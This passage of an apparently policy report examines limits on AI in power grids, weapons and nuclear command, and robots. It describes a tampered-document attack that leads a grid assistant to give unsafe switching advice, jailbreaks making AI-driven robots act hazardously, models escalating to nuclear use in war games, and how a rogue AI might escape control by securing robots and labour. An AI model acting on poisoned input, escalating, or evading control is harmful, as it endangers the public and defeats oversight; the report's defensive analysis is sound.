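
### NERC and the operator's final say

In its 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, NERC treated the use of AI as already under way and held that operators should have the final say. CISA instead starts by asking utilities to consider whether an established technology would do the job. Both agree that a person should remain responsible for important decisions.

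An operator can have the final say over a switching plan or the next day's generation schedule, but can't approve each action of a device that responds within milliseconds. For those devices, engineers need the final say over the settings and over whether the device goes into service. Even with slower decisions, an operator who gets 30 seconds to accept a recommendation has only formal authority, because that is too little time to evaluate it.

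Unlike NERC's reliability standards, a white paper is not mandatory. NERC's regional bodies have continued to work on the subject. The agenda for a talk by Texas RE (2026), the regional body for Texas, included examples of AI in grid operations and ways to reduce AI's risks.

NERC has also had to deal with AI as a source of electricity demand. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) presents its programme for data centres and other large computing loads. The programme followed a July 2024 incident in which the grid suddenly lost data-centre demand. NERC set up a task force that October and issued an industry alert in September 2025. When a large load disappears, the grid's frequency rises and generators have to reduce their output quickly. Keeping AI out of the control room does not address this problem, because data centres affect the grid by using electricity.

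### A corrupted record in the control room

Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which a tired grid operator accepts unsafe switching advice from an AI assistant. The advice is based on a tampered document, which might be one of the assistant's notes on grid topology (how the lines connect).

Suppose three lines, A, B and C, supply a city that is using 180 megawatts. Each line can safely carry 100 megawatts. A storm has knocked out C, so A and B carry 90 each. An attacker changes the topology note to state that C is back in service. The assistant then advises disconnecting A to investigate a suspected fault. According to the note, B and C would then carry 90 megawatts each, but because C is still out, B would have to carry all 180. If B's relay disconnected the overloaded line, the city would lose power.

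Some parts of bounded deployment would do little here. Read-only access would keep the assistant from opening the breaker itself, but the tired operator would accept its advice and open the breaker. Requiring human approval fails for the same reason. Isolation from other networks doesn't help if the false note arrives through an approved channel.

Checks on the reference material might stop the attack earlier. A digital signature would reveal changes made to the note after its author signed it, but not a false note signed on an author's computer that the attacker controlled. Thapa and colleagues also want decision-support systems to check that sources are current and to detect conflicts between them. Comparing the note with live measurements would show that C, supposedly back in service, was carrying no power.

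The most dependable barrier in this case would be a conventional calculation that checks the operator's switching plans before they reach the breaker. It would use live measurements to work out the load on every line after the switching, and reject any plan that put more than 100 megawatts on B. Thapa and colleagues propose a similar layer, a runtime assurance envelope, which specifies what an AI may do and which conditions it must never violate. The calculation must use data that the attacker hasn't changed, because it would approve the plan if it relied on the same topology note.

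Being able to reverse the action also helps, but only for a short time. Suppose B can carry the overload for ten minutes. If detection takes one minute, confirming the alarm takes three and getting approval to close A takes five, the operator has one minute left to close A. Thapa and colleagues therefore measure the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment, not just the speed of the detector. Once B has disconnected, closing A would put all 180 megawatts on A and overload it, so the operator would first have to cut off at least 80 megawatts of demand.

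Other software should not treat the assistant's conclusion as a confirmed fact. If it does, the false status of line C could spread to the maintenance schedule and the next day's plan, and stay there even after someone corrects the original note. The utility would need to quarantine the note and find every tool that had used it.

Human approval would work much better with an independent calculation behind it. A utility could build some of this from methods grid operators already use, such as calculating line loads before switching. But Thapa and colleagues leave complete bounded-deployment architectures to future research, and their scenario doesn't measure how often the safeguards would succeed.

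### What European law covers

The EU AI Act does not ban AI from controlling infrastructure. It classifies a system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, make human oversight possible and monitor performance after the system reaches the market.

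Much depends on what "safety component" means. Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory introduction, describes these as components that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples are water-pressure monitoring systems and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

Volkova and colleagues object that safety and normal operation are often inseparable in a grid. Voltage and frequency control keep the grid safe, but they are also necessary for it to function. A provider could therefore argue that an AI controlling frequency is essential to operation rather than a safety component, and so is exempt from the high-risk duties. If that argument succeeded, the rules would cover an AI that monitored water pressure but not one whose failure could black out a region.

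The provider's argument is open to challenge. Article 3 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also counts a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, and frequency control seems to qualify. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. Still, utilities and vendors need to know their obligations before a court rules, so the supplementary power-sector legislation that Volkova and colleagues suggest would be a better way to settle the question.

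The control-room assistant is harder to classify. It fits the recital poorly because it gives advice on many subjects and doesn't directly protect anything, but bad switching advice from it could endanger a city. The recital also excludes components intended only for cybersecurity, so an AI that defends a plant against intruders might be exempt from the high-risk duties even if it can disconnect a controller.

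The duties, originally due to apply to infrastructure in August 2026, have also been delayed. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 revised the schedule for several high-risk obligations. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, including infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

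The delay gives standards bodies and companies more time to prepare, but it also gives utilities another 16 months to install AI, and perhaps come to depend on it, before the requirements apply. European utilities could avoid much of this problem by writing the requirements into their contracts now.

### State laws and national comparisons

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so many of the binding rules come from the states. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 covers critical infrastructure controlled fully or partly by AI. Anyone who deploys such a system must develop a risk management policy that considers a recognised standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI framework.

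The Montana act permits AI control if the deployer has a policy. Its broader purpose is to protect private computing from government restrictions, which must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Blackouts certainly affect public safety, but a state ban on all AI in the grid might be hard to defend as narrow. A rule against unsupervised AI control of circuit breakers would probably be easier to justify.

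Prabhakar and colleagues offer a method for comparing such rules across countries. One of its 25 criteria, on how AI systems connect to other systems, covers containment research, deployment restrictions and emergency protocols. Assessors give scores from 1 (no relevant provision) to 5 (a detailed provision that identifies who must do what). Other criteria concern whether a responsible person can pause or restrict an AI and whether critical services can continue when something goes wrong.

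The criterion on connections counts for 4 per cent of the overall score by default, so a country with the lowest score on it and top marks on everything else would still average 4.84 out of 5. Prabhakar and colleagues sensibly report the categories separately, since the total could hide such a gap. Their method leaves out state and provincial laws unless the assessor chooses to include them, so Montana's infrastructure rule would not normally raise the United States' score.

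High marks would show only that a country had good rules on paper. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses whether high-risk systems need approval, licensing or filing and, more practically, whether an authority has begun to suspend, withdraw or restrict an AI system since 2024. For a power grid, a regulator could go further and require utilities to practise running without their AI.

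## AI in weapons and nuclear command

No authority can hold rival armed forces to the same limits on AI, as a national regulator can with utilities. Each government writes its own rules and can loosen them when it fears falling behind. Military AI also covers everything from ordering supplies to warning of a missile attack, so proposals and rules vary widely by use.

### Four military roles

In office and logistics work, AI drafts reports, orders spare parts and plans shipments. Its mistakes mostly waste time and money, and staff can usually correct them. In intelligence work, AI sorts images and intercepted messages and recommends targets, while a person decides whether to attack. Some weapons select and attack targets themselves. Nuclear forces rely on sensors that warn of incoming missiles and on a chain of command that authorises and carries out a launch.

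| Role | Restriction proposed | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| Office and logistics work | Limits on what the AI can access, but no general exclusion | Ordinary procurement and computer-security rules |
| Intelligence and target recommendation | Stricter oversight whenever AI advises on lethal force | The general law of war, but no treaty on the software itself |
| Weapons that select and engage targets | A treaty that bans some and restricts the rest | The law of war and national rules, such as a US directive on human judgement |
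| Nuclear warning and launch | No AI control of launch, and human checks on warnings | Political declarations and a US statement of policy |

A military can move a general-purpose agent from one role to another without buying a new weapon. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) quotes a US Defense Department plan to develop AI agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Days later, the department's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct many autonomous vehicles in plain language. An agent first used to summarise reports could also direct those vehicles, and a rule that applied only to the vehicles would not cover it.

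### Rules for weapons

The United States defines lethal autonomous weapons as those that can find, choose and attack a target "without further intervention by an operator". Critics object that this definition could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals, already fits the definition, but its simple tracking makes it predictable.

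Simmons-Edler and colleagues would instead apply stricter oversight to systems that meet two conditions. The system must depend on machine learning to work, in a way that brings risks such as misidentified targets. It must also contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if it only provides advice. This would cover targeting software such as Israel's Lavender, as well as Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its targets and reportedly uses AI to find them.

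The main US rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the directive exempts some defensive systems and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive binds only the department's own staff, and the department can rewrite it. It covers weapon systems, so it largely excludes planning software that only supplies them with targets.

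The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict other autonomous weapons, but governments have not agreed on one. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution calling for further consultations on autonomous weapons. The United States supported it but opposed the next year's version. Such resolutions do not bind governments.

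### Promises about nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have declared in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

The best-known commitment came from Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, who met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House reported that both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was political, included no inspections or penalties, and does not legally bind their successors.

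The wording also leaves a large gap, because a president could decide to launch after an AI wrongly reported an attack, and the decision would still count as human. The Biden administration went further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It promised a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it, but a later administration can replace such a review.

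Congress included a statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The act also mentions the validation of communications from command authorities, so it covers more than the launch itself. However, courts would have very little to enforce, because the provision is a statement of policy and uses the word "should".

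In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Several nuclear-armed states, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. Their votes suggest that a state can promise to keep humans in charge and still resist outside pressure over how it does so.

### A supplier's limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

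A developer can also restrict military use of its model by contract. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried this with the US Defense Department and ended up in two lawsuits.

According to Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy for government customers, and in September it insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department held that no private vendor should dictate how it may lawfully use technology it has acquired, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains.

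In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and in March sent it notices under two statutes. The label threatened a contract worth up to $200 million and Anthropic's business with other military suppliers.

Courts ruled in opposite ways on the two designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck one down as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She accepted that the department could choose another vendor. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also found Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national-security systems.

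On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant under the statute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the grounds that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

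The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, though the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse. Two days later the request was still undecided, and Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

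The department is reasonably concerned that software might refuse an order during an operation. It is also odd for a private company to decide what an elected government's army may do. But the Washington ruling makes it risky for a supplier to be open about its limits, and other developers may respond by setting fewer. Even if Anthropic wins, its restrictions apply only to Claude and the department can buy a different model, so lasting limits would have to come from Congress.

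### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated wars. In the first widely discussed experiment, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, each of five models ran eight imaginary nations through a 14-day crisis, in ten simulations per condition. All five escalated, and some used nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced these models.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of this experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tried to make it escalate less. They scored actions from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear attack. The average score per nation fell from 6.37 to 3.33 when they almost eliminated the randomness in the model's output, and to 2.76 when they told the model to write about de-escalation before acting. That instruction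 also reduced the number of nuclear actions to zero.

From this they conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is weak because they ran each version only ten times. Even if a quarter of simulations ended in nuclear use over the long run, ten in a row would avoid it about 6 per cent of the time. Their result does show that easy precautions can help.

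In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

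Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets in a limited area, appeared in 95 per cent of games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but chose it deliberately only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action or threat, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another, but he concedes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

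The game also pushed models towards escalation. Accidents in the game could only make an action more aggressive, and they occurred in 86 per cent of matches. The instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", but some of its behaviour may have come from the role he gave it.

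Two later experiments asked models for single decisions. In one, Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers but chose to make a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent. Threats and use together averaged 31 per cent of answers when the model advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when it advised the United States.

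Repeating a question often changed the answer. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An officer who asked only once would not know whether asking again would change the answer. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models with 30 runs for every combination of three scenarios and four languages. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every scenario and language.

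Jensen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, which almost never chose nuclear use in their experiment. The difference probably comes largely from how the question was posed. Touchent presented the decision as a board game, told the model that its leaders expected to win, made a launch the winning move and did not mention civilians. An instruction to do all its reasoning in English also raised Claude Sonnet's launch rate in the same scenario from 40 to 93 per cent, so an apparently neutral instruction can undo the kind of improvement that Elbaum and Panter found.

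The length of a crisis explains some of the gap between Payne's 95 per cent and the figure of under 2 per cent. His games lasted almost 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn, or about 31 in all. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent. At 10 per cent per decision, it would be 96 per cent. Decisions in a real crisis are not independent, but even a low rate on single questions can be alarming if officers consult the model dozens of times.

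### What the simulations leave out

Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice questions leave out options a real leader has, such as telephoning the opponent, consulting allies or waiting for better information. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it 19 per cent of the time, often to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. They also have no answers from human experts to compare with the models', so their figures can't show whether an AI adviser would be more aggressive than the officers it advised.

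The experiments also have the model make nuclear decisions, although Payne writes that nobody proposes this for language models. A more likely system would use its own instructions, documents and tools to summarise intelligence or draft options, and staff would read its output before a leader did. A bad summary might do harm even if it did not recommend an attack. To measure that danger, researchers would have to test the complete system with the officers who use it.

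None of these studies can therefore estimate how likely an AI is to start a war. They do show that a model's advice can change with a deadline, the language used, or chance, which is a serious fault in any adviser on nuclear weapons.

### The case for exclusion

Speed is dangerous in weapons because an opponent may respond to a mistake before anyone has noticed it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an autonomous system that patrols a tense border, mistakes warning shots for an attack, and fires back. If the other side also uses automated weapons, the exchange could escalate within seconds. Human soldiers also misread warning shots, but rarely along an entire border at once, as copies of one model might.

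Armies also cannot test weapons under all the conditions of a real war. A targeting model trained on vehicles in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that even a model trained on many landscapes may fail elsewhere if engineers tuned it during trials in Europe. An enemy will also use decoys and jamming that the designers didn't expect. This problem is worst in nuclear command, because nobody has data from a war between nuclear powers or can run a realistic trial.

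These arguments are strongest for nuclear launch, where one error could kill millions, and much weaker for ordering spare parts. They also apply to target recommendation, even when a person makes the decision, because people tend to defer to a machine that is usually right.

### Rivals, deterrence and unverifiable bans

The main argument against exclusion is that rivals won't wait. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a strong military increasingly depends on AI weapons and on "carefully integrating AI into command and control". Hendrycks also co-wrote the 2023 paper that proposes keeping AI out of high-risk settings until it has been conclusively shown to be safe.

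The 2025 strategy recommends adoption even though it lists meaningful human control over AI-assisted command among its "wicked problems", meaning open-ended problems without a purely technical fix. The 2023 standard would not allow adoption while such a central safety problem remains unsolved. The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, however, since "carefully" could mean a great deal of testing. Wang also had a commercial interest, because he ran Scale AI, which was selling AI to the US military.

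The argument from competition is convincing for some defensive weapons. A ship under attack by dozens of missiles can't wait for an officer to approve each shot, and navies have used automatic defensive guns for decades. A country that gave them up would put its crews at risk. This reasoning doesn't extend to every weapon, since an army choosing a building to bomb usually has more time.

Some strategists see an advantage in automating nuclear retaliation, because an enemy who doubts that a leader would order a strike might still believe that a machine would launch one. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automation may make nuclear threats more credible for this reason. However, the machine could retaliate after a false alarm. A country whose missile submarines can survive an attack has little need for automated retaliation, because its leaders can order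 a strike hours later.

Limits on AI in weapons and nuclear command would also be hard to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that no method exists to check whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a government could show them a system that requires human approval and later remove that requirement in a software update.

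This is a good reason to doubt a treaty on all military AI, but a poor reason to automate nuclear launch. A country that keeps people in charge of its own missiles is safer from accidents whether or not its rivals do the same. A government that cannot verify what a rival's model will do in a crisis should also question how well it understands its own model.

### Human approval when minutes are available

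Most of the rules above rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one after misidentifying them as threats. The crews had the authority to intervene, but they had little time and little information beyond the system's own display.

Target recommendation should allow more time for review, since many targets will still be there an hour later. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that staff sometimes spent about 20 seconds reviewing a person whom the AI system Lavender had marked as a target. The officers put its error rate at about 10 per cent. Israel's military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts examine targets independently.

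An AI can create time pressure by recommending targets faster than people can review them. Suppose it recommends 1,000 targets and a proper review of each takes half an hour. Reviewing them all would take 500 hours, or more than 60 eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one officer could finish in less than a shift, but could do little more than confirm that each record looks normal. If 10 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, the officer would have to catch about 100 wrong targets this way. For human approval to be an effective check, an army has to limit recommendations to the number its staff can investigate.

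A nuclear missile from Russia takes roughly half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than half that. In that time, officers must detect the launch, assess it and brief the president, and any order must reach the forces, so the president may have less than ten minutes to decide.

Even a few minutes can be enough for a person to overrule a machine if they have grounds to disagree with it. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the attack. An AI that combined the satellite and radar data into a single verdict with "98 per cent confidence" might have left him without these reasons for doubt.

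AI could still help by speeding up the assessment of warnings and leaving leaders more time to think. For that to work, officers need to see the separate sensor readings as well as the AI's conclusion, and at least one source of warning should not pass through the AI. Officers also need to be able to reject a warning without fear of punishment, and the system must not launch if nobody answers.

Governments can also remove much of the time pressure by planning to retaliate only after an attack has been confirmed on the ground. This requires expensive forces and communications that would survive the attack. But a president who does not have to launch before the missiles land has much less need for an AI to assess whether they are coming.

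## Limits on robot bodies and physical control

Most robots are civilian machines that move boxes, clean floors or weld car parts. A limit on embodiment (direct AI control of physical machines) has to allow this work, so the case for it differs from the case against autonomous weapons. Its supporters also have to explain what a robot would let an AI do that it can't already do by sending messages and running code.

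### What a body adds

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) uses the term "embodiment gain" for the abilities a model acquires when engineers connect it to sensors and actuators (parts that move things, such as motors and valves). The most obvious gain is the ability to apply force directly. A chatbot's bad advice on lifting a patient does harm only if a nurse follows it, but a robot running the same model can drop the patient.

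Sensors give the AI its own source of facts. In the earlier example of the storm-damaged lines, a camera on an inspection robot could have shown that line C was still down, whatever the tampered note said. But sensors also reduce the owner's control over what the AI knows and give attackers another way to attack the system. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that false sensor signals can mislead an AI's decisions and that compromised control software can change how a robot moves. It recommends analysing computer security and physical safety together.

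Maintenance matters most in arguments about loss of control. Data centres keep running because people replace failed parts, repair cooling pumps and operate power stations. An AI with enough capable robots could do this work without them.

### Dependence on human labour

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five "survival dependencies" of an AI system operating outside anyone's control: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. Without robots, the system would need people to run the factories and power stations, and those people could refuse. Gruetzemacher argues that the system would need all five to operate globally but could survive locally with only some of them. Taking away its robots might therefore limit its growth without shutting it down.

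According to The Sociable, a RAND study of human extinction concluded that an AI would have to persuade or deceive people and survive without human maintainers to pose a true extinction threat.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long AI will depend on people. Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, defines self-sufficient AI as systems that could keep growing their own population without any human labour. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist, puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. Cotra guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people, and Lee accepts that figure.

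An AI could become dangerous well before it can do without human helpers entirely. Cotra points out that an AI that needed only thousands of helpers might get by with coerced people or willing defectors. Lee doubts that thousands would ever be enough, because mines, forests and cables are scattered around the world and each needs somebody nearby.

Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a prototype with human abilities and 100 million to a billion affordable robots. A simple calculation gives a similar range. If factories made 10,000 suitable robots in the first year and doubled their output every year, the total would pass 100 million in the 14th year and a billion in the 17th, assuming that none wore out. But both timelines start only once a suitable robot exists, and Lee doubts that today's humanoids qualify.

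Human labour is a safeguard only if workers can tell that something is wrong and are able to stop working. A technician who replaces drives in a data centre doesn't know what every program there is doing, and an AI that could pay wages might keep the technician at work for a long time. Dependence on human labour also doesn't protect against an AI that causes a disaster by mistake or has no interest in its own survival. Cotra adds that a superintelligent AI might do without robots by designing tiny self-replicating machines based on biology, though Lee thinks this could take decades.

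### How far general models already drive robots

*Gemini Robotics* (2025) presents Google models that control robots, including one that engineers adapted to a new two-armed robot. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) presents Thea, a system that lets a general AI agent direct a mobile robot one physical action at a time.

Commercial use of humanoid robots is still modest. According to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*, people in San Francisco can hire a humanoid cleaner from Tau Robotics for $30 an hour, but human operators supervise it remotely. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told KQED that humanoids capable of practical tasks are at least ten years away. They walk and do backflips well but are clumsy with objects. He attributes the clumsiness partly to a lack of data. By his estimate, developers trained large language models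 on the equivalent of 100,000 years of data, while the largest dataset for humanoids holds about one year.

Cotra also thinks that robots' "brains" limit them more than their bodies do. Lee puts more weight on hands, energy use and repairs. If 10,000 robots each broke down once a week and each repair took four hours, they would need 40,000 hours of repair work a week, or about 1,000 full-time mechanics. Until robots can repair one another, a larger fleet makes its operator more dependent on people.

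A robot too clumsy for housework can still be dangerous. In Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, a researcher says his team made a range of AI-controlled robots do hazardous things using only text prompts. Developers had trained the models to refuse harmful requests, but the models did not reliably refuse once they controlled robots. This is a strong reason to put the main safeguards outside the model.

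### Who has proposed limits

Few people have proposed limiting AI's control of robot bodies. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper on the danger of an attacker or a rogue AI hijacking robots in large numbers, gives the most explicit list of such limits. One of its example policies would ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, from the controllers of mobile robots, cars and drones. Narrow AI would steer them instead. Another would forbid an AGI to build or download robot controllers without direct human authorisation.

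Vermeer and colleagues also want designers to leave out hardware that a robot doesn't need. A vacuum cleaner without arms is of little use to a hijacker, and a robot without a powerful onboard computer can't run a large model by itself. This advice is easier to apply than the ban on AGI, because an inspector can look for arms and processors but would struggle to decide whether a model counts as AGI.

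They would ban armed, generally capable, AGI-enabled robots from all civilian use, and keep even simple robots out of places such as military command centres. They do not recommend a general ban on capable robots, because they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks in most settings and doubt that inspectors could check so many machines.

Gruetzemacher focuses on emergencies and proposes that the response to a serious incident include disabling or recalling robots. He also suggests that hardware or firmware should stop robots from working unless they regularly receive cryptographic authorisation from human-controlled infrastructure.

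Neither paper proposes a cap on the number of robots. A cap would help keep AI dependent on human labour, but regulators would have to decide which machines count, and a cap in one country could move production elsewhere.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats the separation of general models from actuators as a claim that a developer might have to support with evidence. Its example is that a system "cannot issue direct actuation commands to industrial equipment". An assessor can test this specific claim, but it is not a proposal to require the separation everywhere.

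Legislators have mostly pursued other aims:

- The American Security Robotics Act would ban the US government from buying or using ground robots made by adversaries such as China. According to Reuters' *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots* (2026), its sponsors fear that the robots could send data to China or take orders from there. The ban depends on where a robot comes from, so an American robot with equally weak security would pass.
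- A Massachusetts bill, which Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* describes, would ban armed robots and the use of robots to threaten, harass or restrain people, with some exceptions. It restricts particular uses and leaves embodiment alone.
- In August 2026, San Mateo County in California told its staff to draft a permit system for humanoids in commercial use. Cartwright (2026), in *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots*, reports that the proposal called for emergency kill switches and constant supervision by a trained person on site. Its author, Ray Mueller, told KQED that he did not intend to prohibit the technology or even put guardrails on it.
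- The AI Kill Switch Act, announced in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Shutting down a model in a data centre might not stop a robot that runs its own copy.

### Limits on speed, force and space

For decades, factories have used fences, locked gates and emergency stops to protect people from dangerous robots. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, revised in 2025, also covers robots that share a space with people. An engineer can make the robot stop when someone enters its area, slow it down as they approach, or limit its force so that contact does not injure them. A safety-rated stop is designed to work, or to leave the machine stopped, even when specified parts fail.

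The distance at which a robot must begin to stop depends on how far the person and the robot can each move before it is at rest. In simplified form,

distance = *v*ₚ × (*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ × *t*ᵣ + *b*,

where *v*ₚ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot, *t*ᵣ is the time the safety system takes to react, *t*ₛ is the stopping time and *b* is the braking distance. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm brakes steadily for 0.4 seconds, covering 0.2 metres. The distance is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres, plus an allowance for measurement error. Slowing the arm to a quarter of its speed would also cut its energy of motion to a sixteenth.

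The calculation doesn't depend on the AI's intentions, so the stop can protect people even from a hostile model, as long as the model can't change the safety system. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends keeping the two separate, with a fast safety layer that enforces hard limits regardless of what the slower planner produces. In Thea, a simple version of this layer filters the movement of the robot's base, and the model can't bypass it. Thea's designers list force limits and safety around people among the open problems.

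An Oxford Martin School researcher argues that nobody can build a physical cage around a machine whose behaviour emerges from its own reasoning. A fence around a factory arm works however its movements are determined, but a household robot can't be fenced off from the people it shares a kitchen with. A humanoid is also harder to stop safely, because it needs power to balance and may fall on someone if the power goes off.

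Force limits also don't prevent some dangers. A robot could move slowly and gently while handing a child a glass of bleach. *Gemini Robotics* uses the term "semantic action safety" for the need to respect physical safety in open, unstructured surroundings. Preventing such mistakes depends largely on the model's understanding, which engineers can't guarantee the way they can limit a motor's speed.

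The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 is due to replace the machinery directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to protect control systems against reasonably foreseeable malicious interference and to let a supervisor stop autonomous mobile machinery remotely. Machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour need an independent assessment if they perform safety functions. A general model that only plans a robot's movements could avoid that assessment, but the rule at least gives manufacturers a reason to leave the emergency stop to a conventional system.

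### People who act for an AI

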